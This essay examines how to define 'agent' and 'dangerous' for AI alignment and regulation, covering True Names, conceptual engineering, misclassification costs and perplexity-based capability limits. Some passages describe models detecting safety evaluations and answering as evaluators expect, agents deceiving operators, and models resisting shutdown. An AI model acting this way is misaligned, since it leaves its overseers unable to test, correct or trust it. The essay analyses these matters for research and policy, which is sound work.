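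The effort score for language models fails this test. Its main requirements are that a model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. The square of the score also meets both requirements, but it would give 4/9 to the model that scored 2/3 for its tower of blocks. Squaring would keep the order of the models on any one task, but it could change their order by average score over several tasks. The score can still be useful, but the size of the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 means little.

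One reader asked why there should be only one right definition. Wentworth answered that requirements may specify a set of definitions, or a fuzzy range, as long as it matches the concept people have in mind.

### Revising many concepts at once

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) explains why researchers find it hard to improve these concepts one at a time. For example, corrigibility is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. We want a corrigible agent not to optimize to deceive its operators, but making that requirement exact takes better concepts of optimizing, deceiving and operators. If we define an optimizer as something that steers the world into a small set of possible states, the "world" has to include the agent's own thoughts, because operators may inspect those thoughts and the agent could deceive them by changing what it thinks. Defining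 corrigibility therefore also requires deciding what counts as part of the world.

Researchers who follow every such link soon have too many questions open and give up. Benson-Tilsen proposes working on all the relevant concepts together, and lists dozens of them, from "belief" to "boundary". For each one, a researcher would:

1. collect clear examples, clear non-examples and cases where it is unclear whether the question makes sense,
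2. collect the formal definitions that capture part of the concept, and note what each leaves out,
3. collect the sentences in which people want to use the concept, and look for conflicts between them,
4. ask whether they could do without the concept, and if not, why not, and
5. invent new concepts, restate the old sentences with them, and see which neighbouring concepts now need to change.

The early steps only have to clarify a concept such as "action" enough to help whoever works on "decision" next, and can leave its definition unfinished.

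Benson-Tilsen judges concepts by whether they are good enough for building advanced AI that is aligned with what people want. But he also thinks that some structure is there to be found. Programmers joke that any complicated program in an older language contains a bad version of half of the language Lisp, because its authors needed Lisp's features and reinvented them poorly. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen expects researchers who ban the word "wanting" to reintroduce the idea under another name, because any useful planner must be directed at something. He also distrusts what he calls "just-in-time philosophy", which revises a concept only when some immediate need forces it. Shimi drew the opposite lesson from his own work and decided to start from applications.

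Benson-Tilsen calls the method conjectural and untested. One reader objected that many concepts on the list, such as probability and information, already belong to mature sciences and do not need new definitions. The reader suggested taking those as fixed and testing theories of the rest on AI agents in simulated worlds. This would make the project much smaller and give researchers a way to discover their mistakes, which the original method largely lacks.

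### Definitions for use

The design view starts from what people want to do with a definition. *What Do You Want That Definition For, Anyway?* (2025), a blog post by an agent foundations researcher, recommends asking its title question whenever a discussion turns into a dispute about words. One of its examples is whether 1 is a prime number. Mathematicians want a theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way, as 6 breaks down into 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 6 would also be 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and they would have to rewrite the theorem to exclude these cases. That is a good reason not to count 1 as prime, and it doesn't depend on what the word "prime" really means.

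The post adds that a definition must exclude things. If a definition of "agent" applies to a rock, a piece of paper and empty space, its author should start again.

*On Conceptual Engineering*, which the same researcher published in December 2025, argues that a concept has to be a natural category, or a property that things really have, and also has to be useful for getting something done. Mathematicians are good at making definitions that lead to theorems, but their definitions often have little to do with things like justice or chairs. Philosophers discuss these things, but often produce definitions too vague to use. The essay proposes combining the strengths of both, and describes the aim as giving True Names to pieces of the world in order to partly control them. It applies this to agents, arguing that people cannot expect to constrain very powerful agents without knowing what an agent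 is.

Wentworth might agree with most of this, but the two views differ when usefulness and naturalness conflict. For example, a regulator might find that the most useful category, such as "systems that can spend money without approval", is not a natural one. The essay offers no rule for choosing between usefulness and naturalness in such a case.

### Matching the world and serving a function

In *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, the philosopher Amie Thomasson separates two ways of choosing concepts. The metaphysical approach is to choose concepts by how well they match the structure of reality, so a good concept "carves the world at its joints". Theodore Sider, who defends this approach, finds it very hard to believe that electrons belong together merely because of something about us. The pragmatic approach, which Thomasson prefers, is to choose concepts by how well they do their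 jobs.

Thomasson's opponents worry that without the metaphysical standard, any concept would be as good as any other. She answers that some words serve to help us predict and explain, and for those words the facts determine which concept works better. A concept that covered lithium on Earth but not on Mars would be a bad one for chemists, because location makes no difference to how lithium reacts. Thomasson has a child with a severe nut allergy, so she needs a category that predicts allergic reactions. "Everything people call a nut" would include doughnuts and leave out cashews. The category "tree nut" is objectively better for her purpose, and an experiment could show it.

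Thomasson doesn't think that every concept has the job of tracking a natural kind. According to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, number words let us state in one sentence a law that would otherwise take infinitely many. Moral words may serve to coordinate people's attitudes. It would be a mistake to criticise such words for not tracking a natural kind. Even "fish" may have different jobs in different places. Biologists do better with a category that excludes whales, but it is much less clear that sailors on an old whaling ship would have.

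Pérez Carballo (2020) also argues in *Conceptual Evaluation* against explaining the value of concepts by how natural they are. He doubts that there is a useful notion of naturalness independent of what we want to know, but he assumes there is one for the sake of argument.

In Thomasson's terms, the dispute about agency is partly about the word's function. A forecaster uses "agent" to predict, so facts about machines can show that one definition is better than another. But if a court uses "agent" to decide who must pay compensation, discoveries about neural networks could not settle the definition on their own.

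### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is, roughly, a category that exists in the world regardless of our interests. The chemical elements are the standard example. In 2026, Beard argued that agency is not a natural kind. On this view, humans are bundles of impulses, habits and emotions, and language models that play characters are no more orderly. The concept of agency helps us make sense of such things, as long as we don't mistake it for the things themselves.

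Beard worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind also assume that it has a perfect form, the maximizer of a single utility function, and that everything else is an imperfect copy. The usual argument for this is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. After three swaps they have their first drink back and are three pennies poorer. People who make this argument conclude that an agent must have consistent preferences or lose out to agents that do.

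Beard replies that the argument assumes that an agent can rank every pair of options. Someone may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, but have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. They can avoid the money pump by refusing to swap careers unless the new one is strictly better, so they don't have to rank the two. One could describe this policy as maximizing something, but one could describe almost any behaviour that way.

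A commenter named Edward asked what Beard meant by "natural kind". He argued that if a kind is natural when it is useful in our best scientific theories, as the philosopher W. V. Quine held, then agency is as natural a kind as many concepts in biology. A stricter standard might exclude agency, but it might exclude most of biology too. Edward also thought that utility maximization belongs to the theory of rationality and is not central to agency, so an objection to one does not refute the other.

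Beard accepted that the argument was really about rationality, but thought people often assume that agents will try to become rational. Beard also doubted that "natural kind" is itself a natural kind, because our interests influence which boundaries look clear to us. After the concession about rationality, the two were much closer than the title question suggests. They agreed that agency is useful in science and disagreed mostly about how misleading the word is.

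*We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Biologists know general principles of life, such as evolution and the limits set by thermodynamics, but they have no short formula for it, and organisms work in many different ways. If agency is similar, researchers may already have most of the concepts they need, spread across fields such as economics, statistics and game theory. A critic replied that the current theory has too many anomalies, as physics did before Einstein, and that a better theory probably remains to be found. The author saw no reason to expect one, since elegant replacement theories are rare outside physics.

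Others doubt that every useful concept has a True Name. One commenter asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be, and pointed out that physicists already had a theory covering everything important in protein folding, yet predicting how proteins fold took the AI system AlphaFold. A defender of the search for True Names replied that concepts usually look messy before someone works them out, and that Newton's early notes on optics are mostly a list of observations. But we remember optics because it worked out, so the example doesn't show that other messy concepts will.

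### Four tests

The two views lead to different expectations about what will happen as research continues. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Do researchers with different purposes arrive at the same definition?
2. Does the definition lead to results that nobody built into it?
3. Can the definition be wrong even though it serves its purpose?
4. Does the definition change when the purpose changes?

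If agency is there to be discovered, we should expect the answers yes, yes, yes and no.

Researchers' definitions of agency converge, but only in part. *a phylogeny of agents* considers an ant colony. The colony changes its trails if you move the food and finds another path if you block one, so most definitions count it as some kind of agent. The kind depends on whom you ask, and an economist might describe the colony as a market. Flint's definition of an optimizing system covers the colony, and so does the lowest level of Dung's goal-directedness. Carlsmith's profile does not, since a colony doesn't understand what it could gain from power over people. The definitions share the idea that agents keep reaching an outcome when circumstances change, but differ on whether agents must plan. Even this agreement is weaker evidence of a discovered concept than it could be, because many of these researchers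 read one another. In contrast, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church started from quite different ideas when they defined computation in 1936, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent.

Wentworth has an explanation of why people with different purposes should converge on similar concepts. A reader had pointed out that mutual information doesn't measure how useful a category is. Suppose you have to guess a number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives you one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, but your best guess will be off by an average of 2.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Wentworth replied that the rough height of a brick wall affects whether a tall person hits their head, whether a bookcase fits and whether the wall shades the neighbour's garden, but hardly anything depends on whether the number of rows of bricks is odd. People with very different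 purposes will therefore all want a concept of height. If agency is like this, a biologist, an economist and a safety inspector should end up with similar concepts of it, because the same facts affect all their work. The reader answered that people overlook whether the number of rows is odd or even partly because they can't trace its effects, which a more capable mind might be able to do.

Definitions of agency have led to results that nobody built into them. The best example is the proof that a system which adapts well to enough changes must contain something equivalent to a causal model of its surroundings, although the definition requires only adaptation and does not mention models. Wentworth would call this the acid test of a True Name, which is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties we expect. But surprising results alone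 do not show that a concept is natural. People invented the rules of chess and still had to discover that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. The result about causal models is better evidence because we can find and examine the systems it describes without using the definition.

It is harder to say whether a definition of "agent" can be wrong. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth described trying to model financial markets as agents. Theorems seemed to imply that any system from which nobody can pump money maximizes the expected value of some utility function, so he looked for the market's utility function. He then found a result in economics that even an ideal market generally has none. For example, suppose Ann and Ben own a plot of land together and accept a trade only if neither objects. They refuse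 to swap the land for a gold bar, because Ben prefers the gold but Ann prefers the land. If they were indifferent between the two, adding a coin to the gold would make them swap, but Ann would still object. Nobody can exploit them, because they never accept a trade that leaves either of them worse off, but no single utility function describes what they do together.

A discoverer who had defined agents as utility maximizers would conclude that the definition was wrong, because it left out a clear case of what they were trying to describe. A designer with the same definition would keep it and say the mistake was believing that it covered every system that nobody can exploit. Both would agree on all the facts about markets, so the test shows which view a researcher holds better than it shows which view is right.

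Definitions of agency change with the purpose, since Carlsmith's profile helps to explain danger but not to assign responsibility. This seems to favour the design view, but the discovery side's best example, mutual information, also changes with the purpose. Suppose someone scrambles a secret number, and that number plus 1, with a strong cryptographic hash function and publishes both results. The results share a great deal of mutual information, but nobody with a real computer could find the connection. An engineer who fears an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power needs zero mutual information, while one who fears only real eavesdroppers needs a concept that takes computing power into account, which most modern encryption relies on. Both concepts can be True Names, each for its own question.

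### Purposes choose the question

The hash example suggests a position between the two views, in which we choose a question to suit our purposes, but the facts determine its answer. In Thomasson's account of nuts, a parent need not care about allergies, but once they do, the facts determine which foods belong on the list. Likewise, "What is an agent?" may have no single answer, but "Which systems will work around an attempt to shut them down?" does, and a researcher can get it wrong. Research therefore involves both stating precisely what job a concept should do and finding out what in the world does that job.

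This position fits the mixed test results better than the other two. It explains why the definitions agree where several purposes depend on the same facts, as with adaptation, and differ elsewhere. It also implies that a designed concept need not be arbitrary.

But designing a concept depends on being able to say what it is for, which is often unclear. *Truth and Ethics in a Pragmatist Functional Metaphysics*, a response to a later book by Thomasson, calls the question of how to identify and assess a concept's functions the standards problem, and considers it the most pressing problem for conceptual engineers. Thomasson can take her purpose for granted because everyone agrees that children should not die of allergies.

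Benson-Tilsen's work suggests a further difficulty, that researchers have to state their purposes in the words they are trying to repair. For example, they might set out to find which systems want power, then learn that some systems gather resources only while playing a greedy character. They may then have to change the question, because "want" no longer separates the cases they care about. In practice, findings also change the questions, so researchers have to go back and forth between the two.

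A good question may also lead to a long list instead of a single definition. Systems that resist shutdown might do so for a dozen unrelated reasons, just as several groups of animals evolved a crab-like shape separately. A list of a dozen warning signs would still be useful to an inspector, but there would be no reason to expect it to cover a thirteenth. Shimi's plan to find a core concept and then fit it to each use relies on this not happening. The result about causal models makes the plan look reasonable for prediction, because it connects adaptation to something that a forecaster needs to know. Nobody has found a similar result that connects adaptation to responsibility.

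## Whether a designed concept can still pick out dangerous systems

A company that has to register its dangerous AI systems would like a definition of "dangerous" that keeps the register short. If we judge definitions only by how well they serve someone's purpose, this one seems fine. A realist would say the basic trouble with designing concepts is that people who can define a concept however it suits them have no reason to make it cover the systems that could hurt someone.

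### Why the purpose requires tracking

Defenders of design can reply that some purposes leave people little choice about where to draw the boundary. Their argument has three premises:

1. A designed concept is good to the extent that it serves its purpose.
2. Alignment researchers want concepts such as "agent" in order to foresee and prevent harm from AI systems.
3. People can use a concept to foresee and prevent harm only if the systems it groups together share whatever causes the harm.

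A good concept of an agent for AI alignment must therefore pick out the dangerous systems reliably and not by coincidence.

Suppose three AI systems caused serious accidents last year, and all three ran on servers in Finland. The category "runs in Finland" may perfectly separate last year's dangerous systems from the safe ones, but running in Finland didn't make them dangerous, so the category will probably fail this year. If all three did their damage by spending money without approval, the category "can spend money without approval" will probably work much better.

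The third premise is a little too strong, because a marker can help people foresee harm without causing it. A falling barometer warns sailors of a storm because low pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Similarly, an inspector might use long written plans as a warning sign if the training that produces them also tends to produce power-seeking. A developer who trained the system to write shorter plans might only make the danger harder to see.

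A concept can also serve a goal well when its members have little in common. De Benedetto (2025), in *Conceptual Progress in Science*, mentions psychologists' work on "goal-derived" concepts such as "things to take on vacation". A passport, a swimsuit and a phone charger are very different objects, and learning that something is on the list tells you little else about it, but the list works well for packing. Dangerous AI systems could be just as varied. We know what happens on vacation, so we can tell whether a new item belongs on the list. We know much less about how an unfamiliar AI system might do harm, so we need some feature that dangerous systems share to judge whether it is one of them.

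Even if all three premises are true, the argument only sets a standard for definitions, without showing that any definition meets it. If Thomasson's category of tree nuts left out cashews, she would quickly notice, because her child would have a reaction. A definition of dangerous AI might get no such correction, so until the first disaster, one that misses every dangerous system would look just as good as one that works.

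### Mixed purposes

People want more than one thing from the concept, contrary to the second premise. Regulators also want a definition that is easy to apply and will stand up in court, and companies want to know in advance which of their products it covers.

O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, describes a case in which another purpose completely determined how a concept was defined. The US government once tried to redefine "torture" to exclude waterboarding so that nobody could accuse it of breaking international conventions, and the new definition was sensible for that purpose.

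O'Madagain replies that a concept's main job is to help people form reliable and informative beliefs. Every use of a concept produces some belief, whereas a government has other ways to stay out of trouble. Other aims may therefore influence a definition only if they don't make the concept worse at this job.

O'Madagain's rule is a good one for a register of dangerous systems, because inspectors will act on what the register leads them to believe. But the rule doesn't specify which beliefs matter. A category of AI systems could support hundreds of reliable beliefs about price, speed and electricity use, and none about danger. To track danger, we also have to decide that foreseeing harm matters more than the other things we could learn. Once people agree on that, they can use their other aims to choose between definitions that track danger equally well. For example, if two tests catch the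 same systems but one takes an hour and the other a month, they can use the quicker one without losing anything.

### Systems that nobody has built yet

People can only fit a definition to the systems they know about, and the next dangerous system may be different. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold made sense as long as more capable models needed more computation.

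By late 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that training a frontier model would take more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, and often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and a rule with the 2023 threshold would have missed them. The amount of computation indicated danger only indirectly, as a marker for capability, and it became less reliable as developers learned to do more with each operation.

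A definition closer to the cause of harm should stay useful longer, which is part of the appeal of Wentworth's True Names. But researchers still have to guess the cause correctly. If AI systems can do harm in twelve ways and researchers know of only ten, even an exact definition of those ten will miss the other two.

### The charge of circularity

Kokotajlo's criterion, that a definition should make the AI risk arguments work, raises a different problem. Suppose someone defines an agent as any system that will seek power if it can. "Agents seek power" is then true by definition. The argument remains valid, but to establish that a company's new model is an agent, we would first have to establish that it will seek power, which is what we wanted to find out. A reader may not notice this, because the model looks like an agent in the ordinary sense.

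The word "poisonous" works the same way. Poisonous mushrooms harm people who eat them by definition, but this doesn't help a forager tell whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous. The forager needs features that can be checked before eating it, such as the white gills, ring on the stem and cup at the base that occur together in the death cap, one of the deadliest species.

A defender of Kokotajlo's approach can therefore answer that a definition is not circular as long as people can check whether a system meets it without knowing whether the system is dangerous. Researchers may choose a property because a risk argument needs it, but they must then find out separately whether a given system has the property and whether systems with it do harm.

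Several definitions can be applied without first deciding whether a system is dangerous. An experimenter can move a mouse's cheese and watch what happens without any view about whether mice are dangerous. Carlsmith chose strategic awareness because his argument needs it, but a tester who doesn't know whether a system would resist shutdown can check whether it is able to work out what would follow from being shut down. The claim that awareness and resistance are linked could still be false.

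Whether a system "pursues objectives" is still partly a matter of judgment, and an inspector who has read about its accidents may, without noticing, be quicker to see objectives in it. To guard against this, inspectors can classify systems before they see the accident records. If they cannot agree without the records, the definition isn't really checkable.

A definition may be easy to check and still pick out the wrong things. According to an old piece of folklore, poisonous mushrooms turn a silver spoon black. A forager can easily see whether the spoon turns black, but that has nothing to do with whether the mushroom is poisonous. The forager also needs evidence that the rule separates poisonous mushrooms from safe ones, and that evidence should come from mushrooms that weren't used to choose the rule.

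To see why, suppose researchers know of six systems, three of which caused harm. They consider twenty yes-or-no properties, and every one of them is in fact as unrelated to danger as a coin toss. Each property has a 1 in 64 chance of sorting all six systems correctly by luck. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

1 − (63/64)²⁰ ≈ 0.27

The researchers therefore have a better than one in four chance of finding a property that is easy to check but fits every known case only by coincidence. They would discover the mistake by testing the property on a seventh and eighth system.

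There may be no cases of the worst harms to study. Nobody has observed an AI system disempower humanity, and researchers can't wait for examples before choosing a definition. They can instead study milder behavior, such as whether systems with a given property tend to work around a block on a file, and rely on theory for the rest. Requiring a concept to be checkable therefore answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves alignment researchers with weaker evidence than the forager has.

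### What mistakes cost

Any definition that people can apply will misclassify some systems, so they have to decide which mistakes they prefer. Suppose 10 out of 100 AI systems are dangerous. A narrow definition flags 4 of the dangerous systems and 2 harmless ones, while a wide definition flags 9 dangerous systems and 30 harmless ones. The narrow definition resembles the 2019 definition of an optimizer, which requires explicit search, and the wide one resembles Flint's, which is based on effects.

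Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous system and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The inspector could also flag nothing or flag everything:

| Policy | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10 | 0 | 10*M* |
| Narrow definition | 6 | 2 | 6*M* + 2*F* |
| Wide definition | 1 | 30 | *M* + 30*F* |
| Flag everything | 0 | 90 | 90*F* |

The wide definition has a lower total loss than the narrow one when *M* + 30*F* < 6*M* + 2*F*, or *M*/*F* > 5.6. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the narrow definition has the lower loss, 20*F* compared with 33*F*. If a miss is ten times as bad, the wide definition has the lower loss, 40*F* compared with 62*F*.

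By the same arithmetic, the inspector should flag nothing when a miss is less than half as bad as a false alarm, and everything when it is more than 60 times as bad. So if people think that missing one system could be incomparably worse than a false alarm, they need enough inspectors to check every system, rather than a better definition of "agent".

The counts in this example's table are matters of fact. The narrow definition misses six dangerous systems, whatever a company would prefer. The ratio *M*/*F* depends on what people care about. It will be high for software that runs a power grid, and lower where an inspection would delay a useful medical tool. If two researchers agree on every count but one puts the ratio at 3 and the other at 100, they will recommend different definitions. They may then argue about what an agent really is, although they disagree only about how bad a miss would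 be.

A limit on inspections can change the result. If the inspector can examine only ten systems, as in the earlier example with Stockfish, ten drawn at random from the wide definition's list of 39 will include about 2.3 dangerous ones on average. Under the narrow definition, the inspector can examine all six flagged systems, find the four dangerous ones, and still have four inspections left. An inspector who is short of time should therefore start with the narrow list, even if missing a dangerous system would be very harmful.

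The inspector could also use the spare inspections to test the definition. Examining ten randomly chosen systems from the 94 that the narrow definition did not flag would give about an even chance of finding at least one of the six it missed. If inspectors check only the systems on the register, those checks cannot show them that it has left out dangerous ones.

### Measures that do not mention a purpose

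Some philosophers think we can compare concepts without first asking what they are for. Paul Égré and Cathal O'Madagain proposed two measures, which O’Madagain restates:

- *Inclusiveness* is the number of things a concept covers.
- *Homogeneity* is the number of properties that those things share, divided by the number of properties that distinguish them. Both numbers come from a fixed list of properties that an observer can perceive.

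If you see a bluebird lay a blue egg, you may conclude that bluebirds lay blue eggs. "All birds lay blue eggs" would tell you more but is much less plausible, because birds vary more than bluebirds do. "The bird I saw yesterday laid a blue egg" is certain but almost useless. A good set of concepts balances covering many things against covering similar things.

This explains why astronomers reclassified Pluto. Pluto was an oddity among the planets for decades, but a category with one member would have been useless for generalising. When astronomers found Eris and similar bodies, they could move Pluto into a category with many members, which left the remaining planets more alike. O'Madagain concludes that the astronomers' new scheme was measurably better and that the rest of us should defer to them.

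Return to the 100 systems, and suppose that the inspector has recorded 20 properties of each, such as its price, its size and whether it controls machinery. One way to divide the systems is by type of product:

- 50 chatbots that share 16 properties and differ in 4, so their homogeneity is 16/4 = 4
- 50 warehouse robots that share 15 and differ in 5, so theirs is 3

Another is to use the wide definition:

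- 39 flagged systems that share 5 properties and differ in 15, for a homogeneity of 0.33
- 61 unflagged systems that share 4 and differ in 16, for a homogeneity of 0.25

Both divisions use two categories to cover the same 100 systems, so they are equally inclusive overall. By Égré and O'Madagain's measures, the division by product is far better.

Suppose that five of the dangerous systems are chatbots and five are robots. An inspector who flags all the robots misses five dangerous systems and raises 45 false alarms, for a total loss of 5*M* + 45*F*. The wide definition gives a loss of *M* + 30*F*, which is smaller for any positive *M* and *F*. The two standards therefore rank the divisions in opposite orders, whatever the ratio of *M* to *F*.

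The measures are also less neutral than they seem, because the result depends on which properties are listed. If the inspector had recorded how each system responds when someone blocks it, corrects it or switches it off, the flagged systems might turn out to be very similar. Égré and O'Madagain limit the list to what observers can perceive, which works reasonably well for birds, but nobody can perceive the relevant properties of software just by looking. An inspector has to choose what to record, and will choose according to what the record is for. The same problem may arise with Pluto, since geologists and astronomers would record different properties.

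Our own sense of which concepts are good can also mislead us. In *Concept Appraisal*, Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate concepts on eight scales, such as how much they knew about a category and how likely its members were to share a newly discovered property. People agreed reliably in their ratings, but four of the eight scales mostly reflected how well they believed they understood the concept. The researchers expect people to resist changing a concept they feel they understand well. "Agent" feels familiar to almost everyone, so people may trust it too much when they use it to sort machines.

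### Two kinds of progress

De Benedetto accepts both standards but distinguishes between them. *Cognitive enhancement* makes a concept a better general tool for storing information, sorting things and drawing inferences, whoever uses it. *Pragmatic optimization* makes a concept better at serving the goals of a particular scientific community. A change of concepts counts as progress if it does either.

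De Benedetto's examples show that a concept can become more useful without cognitive enhancement. Economists once measured a nation's well-being mainly by its economic output, and many now use indicators that also cover health, education and the environment. The new concept is messier than the old one, and several indicators compete to measure it. De Benedetto therefore sees no cognitive enhancement in the change, but a large gain for economists who want to know how well people live. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that concepts improve as their boundaries come to match natural kinds. De Benedetto argues that the change would look like a step backwards by that standard.

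The opposite happened when mathematicians replaced several definitions of a group, a structure used to study symmetry, with one abstract definition. The new concept unified results from number theory, geometry and algebra, but De Benedetto argues that it served no specific goal mathematicians had at the time.

The formal definition of an algorithm was an improvement in both respects. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to know whether there are problems that no step-by-step method can solve. A proof would have to cover every possible method, including those nobody had thought of, so they first needed an exact definition of a method. Once they had one, they could settle several open questions.

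Researchers who look for a True Name of agency hope to repeat this success. They may instead get something like national well-being, an untidy set of indicators that is still good enough to guide decisions. Inspectors could use such a concept, but it would be a mistake to expect it to explain how minds work in general, or to reject it because it doesn't.

De Benedetto's rule does not help much to choose between the two ways of dividing the 100 systems. Under this rule, changing from product types to the wide definition is progress because the wide definition serves the inspector's goal better, but changing back is also progress because product types are the better general tool. When the two dimensions conflict, someone still has to decide which matters more for the work at hand.

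### How tracking decays

A definition that tracks danger on the day someone writes it can stop doing so, because people and models respond to it.

*Developers adjust to the definition.* Suppose a rule covers any system that can run for more than an hour without human approval. A company could make its system ask an employee to click "continue" every 59 minutes. The system would be as dangerous as before, but the rule would no longer cover it. If three of the nine dangerous systems that the wide definition catches escaped this way, its cost would rise from *M* + 30*F* to 4*M* + 30*F*. The wide definition would then have a lower cost than the narrow one only when *M*/*F* is above 14, instead of 5.6.

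Some changes made to avoid a rule are welcome, though. If a company escapes the rule by removing its system's ability to spend money without approval, and that ability was what made the system dangerous, the rule has worked. A definition therefore resists harmful evasion when the easiest way to fall outside it is to make the system safer. This is another reason to prefer definitions close to the cause of harm, since a developer can usually change a mere sign of danger without much effort.

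*Models behave differently when they suspect a test.* When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

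The figure of 96 per cent makes it hard to measure whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. A tester has to compare cases with and without suspicion, and only about four in 100 tests would be without it. If the model misbehaved in 3 per cent of unsuspecting cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those four would be 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent. The figure also doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, because a model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use would have no way to save its good behaviour for tests.

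This affects some definitions more than others. To apply Flint's definition, the adaptation test or the effort score, a tester has to set up a situation and watch how the system responds. If the system recognises the test, the tester may learn only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Definitions that refer to a model's internal workings are less affected, but interpretability researchers can't yet apply them reliably. Testers can make their tests more realistic by avoiding inconsistent data and implausible tool responses, which can reveal a test. They can also monitor systems in normal use, where misbehaviour has real consequences.

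Beard worries that writing about AI systems as goal-directed could help to make them so, because new models learn from such texts. To show how ideas about agency can affect behaviour, Beard compares two imaginary people. One regards the self as an illusion and tries to dissolve it through meditation, while the other believes that only well-designed incentives stop neighbours from murdering each other for their rings. Neither has a better theory of agency than the other, but their theories affect how they behave. Beard thinks the same is probably true of AI.

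In this case the definition would stay at least as accurate, and might become more so, because more systems would come to fit it. Suppose researchers publish many papers predicting that AI agents will resist shutdown, and later models learn from these papers how AI agents are supposed to act and do resist it. The researchers would seem to have been right. Their definition would pick out dangerous systems, but partly because it had helped make some of them dangerous.

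Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on data that differ only in whether they include such texts, and then comparing how the copies respond to shutdown. If the effect is large, developers could leave the texts out of the training data. That seems better than asking researchers to stop writing about a danger that people need to understand, but a model that has never read about these problems will be less useful to people who work on them.

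### Perplexity as a speed limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for governing AI development by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

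The proposed yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who published the company's own measurements on 22 November. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. The calculation has two steps:

- loss: the average of −ln *p*, which is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 ≈ 1.39
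- perplexity: *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

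Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. One person quoted there was not sure perplexity was exactly right but considered it much better than computation alone, because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. The Claude models that stayed under 10²⁶ operations support this point, since a measure of what a model has learned would not exclude them because they took less computation to train.

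Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and each matches a problem that designed concepts face in general.

The first problem is that a limit based on loss misses a newer kind of progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, and the loss does not reflect what the model learns at this stage. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower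 loss than o3, but it scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, which could produce both a false alarm and a miss, in the terms of the earlier example.

The second drawback is that developers could easily evade the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would have almost no downside for them. Developers would be tempted to make their models look worse than they are, whereas testers know how to guard against the opposite temptation, which is the usual one with benchmarks.

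The third problem is that a limit counting only pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could therefore escape the definition by training its models in a less safe way.

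A common limit on loss would also be hard to apply in practice. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the companies' curves are comparable. Companies would need to measure loss on the same texts, and even then a company could keep its loss on those texts high by training mainly on material unlike them.

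Kaplan's objections mostly concern whether perplexity tracks capability. Even if it did so perfectly, it would cover only one of the three properties in Carlsmith's profile. A model could predict text extremely well without making plans or understanding what it could gain from power. Pachocki's plan partly allows for this, because it requires developers to show that they can monitor a model past the limit, and does not depend on every such model being dangerous. Used this way, perplexity is a wide definition, and its main drawback is that it delays harmless models.

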